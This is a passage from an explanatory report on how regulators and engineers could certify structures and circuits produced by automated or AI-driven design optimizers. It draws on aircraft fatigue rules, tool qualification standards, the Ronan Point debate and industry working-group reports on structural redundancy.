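The evidence can include a record of successful use, a review of the tool's development, or tests of the tool. DO-254 similarly lets a company skip qualification if it independently assesses the tool's output.

The second row is easy to misapply. Equivalence checking is very likely to catch a synthesis error that changes a circuit's normal function, but it can't detect a merger of redundant copies. A company therefore has to answer the second question separately for each kind of error. Otherwise, it may wrongly decide that a synthesis tool needs no qualification because equivalence checking will catch the tool's errors.

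Qualifying a design tool is particularly difficult when AI agents rewrite it, as in VPR-Evolve, because the evidence applies to one version and the agents may produce a new one every few minutes. It is probably more practical to leave the optimizer unqualified and collect evidence for a smaller program that checks its output. Beltrame's InFault, for example, checks a finished netlist for broken redundancy. Such a program rarely needs to change, and the company can store it where the agents can't edit it.

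### Approving one design out of hundreds

Suppose an optimizer produces 500 versions of the ten-storey building, and each column removal takes a minute to simulate. Checking one version against all 300 removals takes five hours. Checking all 500 takes 2,500 hours on one processor, or about a day on 100. If each version instead needed a year-long fatigue test, as an aircraft part might, the tests would take 500 years on one test rig.

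Engineers can therefore simulate damage to every candidate but physically test only a few. Simulating damage during the search keeps protection in the design, and physical tests then show whether the chosen design is actually protected and where the simulation was wrong. A regulator normally needs evidence only for the design that someone will build, since the other 499 can't hurt anyone. But if the search ignores damage, the winner may well fail the final check, and the engineers will have to start again.

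A company that builds many versions of a design needs approval for each one. The FAA's 2011 guidance lets a manufacturer show that the stresses in a new structure are no higher than in a verified design of similar shape, materials and ease of inspection. This saves a lot of testing, but it relies on a judgement that the two designs are similar, and that kind of judgement was wrong for the 707-300.

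Small changes make that judgement harder. Suppose each new version raises the stress at one point in the structure by 1%, and engineers compare it only with the version before. Each step looks harmless, but after 50 steps the stress is 64% higher. Engineers should compare each version with the last one tested.

The aircraft rule allows approval before the fatigue test of the full structure is complete, but no aircraft may then fly more than half the number of cycles tested so far. If the test has simulated 10,000 flights, the limit is 5,000. A redesign that invalidates the test would presumably restart the count, which limits how often a manufacturer can practically change the main structure.

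### What regulators say about AI-designed parts

Regulators' recent work on AI has mostly covered AI that runs inside a product. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, which covers how to show that machine-learning systems are trustworthy. A bracket designed by AI contains no such system, so it would have to meet the same structural rules as any other bracket.

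Standards bodies have started to address AI as a design tool. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes between using AI to develop a safety function and using it to perform one. The report provides guidance rather than requirements, so a company cannot certify against it.

The Transport Airplane Metallic and Composite Structures Working Group (TAMCSWG), an industry group that advises the FAA on aircraft structures, has taken a similar view of new materials. Its report, TAMCSWG (2018), concludes that a performance-based rule doesn't need to name particular materials, though new ones may need more guidance. In the follow-up, *Single Load-Path Structures* (2021), the group expects better guidance on testing and manufacturing controls to cover 3D printing as well, a common way to make generatively designed parts.

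### Do outcome-based rules rely on human habits?

Engineers and politicians were already arguing about outcome-based rules in the parliamentary debate on the Ronan Point regulations (Hansard, 1970). Nicholas Ridley, an MP and civil engineer, wanted the law to require only that a building withstand an explosion, and to leave the calculations to codes of practice. He argued that new methods would soon make detailed rules out of date. He also complained that civil servants had "plucked out of the air" the figure of 5 pounds per square inch, and that designers would get no credit for providing vents for the blast. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Institution's comments to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government* (1969) had also criticized the government for taking the evidence on gas explosions too literally.

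Ridley's argument also applies to optimizers. A rule that a building must survive the loss of any column still works for a building with a new shape, while a list of approved connections may not. Ronan Point showed the weakness of detailed rules. According to the Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Structural design failures*, designers had used a code that was written mainly for concrete frames cast in place and did not properly cover how to connect panels.

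But a rule can also depend on design habits it doesn't mention. Arup's *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse* (2011), a study for the British government, found that the guidance had hardly changed in 40 years while buildings had changed greatly. Column spacing had grown from typically 6 metres in both directions to 12 by 13.5 metres or more, partly because of better analysis and more computing power. Solid partition walls and masonry infill, once common, had almost disappeared. Arup concluded that these and other changes had "indisputably diminished the robustness of our buildings".

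Losing a column at the edge of a building leaves two bays, or 72 square metres, without their usual support on the old grid, and 324 square metres on the newer one. Arup recommended reviewing whether designing for the loss of one element was still enough. Human engineers made these changes over decades, and an optimizer working to the same guidance could make similar ones much faster.

The dispute over aircraft is about redundancy itself. The FAA asked industry advisers whether to put an explicit fail-safe requirement back into the damage-tolerance rule. In AAWG (2017), the report of the Airworthiness Assurance Working Group, regulators said the rule had lacked this requirement since the 1978 amendment. Manufacturers replied that their design practices already provided some of this protection, so a new standard would not necessarily make existing designs safer. But they accepted that it could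 reduce the risk of some companies designing only to "the strict minimum" in future. Regulators worried that if the new standard was lower than current practice, manufacturers might lower their practice to match it.

The group could not agree on a rule. In a vote on three options, nine members favoured changing only the guidance, four wanted to amend the damage-tolerance rule and one preferred a new design rule. TAMCSWG reported in 2018 that everyone involved considered this protection important, but that manufacturers' methods differed too much for a workable regulation. It suggested allowing single load paths only where multiple ones were impractical. By 2021 it had rejected that suggestion as "too prescriptive", hard to enforce and costly without a clear benefit, and its members agreed unanimously that the existing rule was sufficient.

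They had a reasonable technical argument. One way to create a second load path is to replace a single part with two back to back, but manufacturers disagree about whether this is safer, and the service record is unclear. Requiring two parts could add weight without adding much protection.

These reports do not discuss automated design, and their conclusion relies partly on manufacturers continuing to do more than the rule requires. An engineer may add a second load path because the company has always done so, but an optimizer that minimizes weight will use a single path if that is lighter and still meets the inspection requirements. Outcome-based rules are therefore likely to work well where they specify the failure to be prevented, as in the column check, and less well where the protection comes from company practice.

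A manufacturer can close much of this gap without waiting for regulators by writing its own practice as a constraint before it runs the optimizer. AAWG quotes suitable wording from a 2003 proposal that the FAA never adopted. The proposal would have required most structures to carry their specified loads after "the complete failure of any single element" or a partial failure between features that stop cracks.
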